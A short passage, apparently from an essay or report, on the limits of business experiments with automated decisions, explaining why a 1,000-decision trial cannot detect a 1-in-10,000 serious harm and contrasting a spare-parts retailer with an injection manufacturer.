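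None of these experiments tested whether staff kept their skills, or who took the blame when something went wrong. They were also not designed to detect rare disasters. If a decision causes serious harm once in 10,000 cases, an experiment with 1,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. A retailer can accept that, because a bad order for spare parts costs it some money. A manufacturer of injections could run a trial of the same size, measure a gain in speed and profit, and still not know whether its reviewers would stop a harmful batch.
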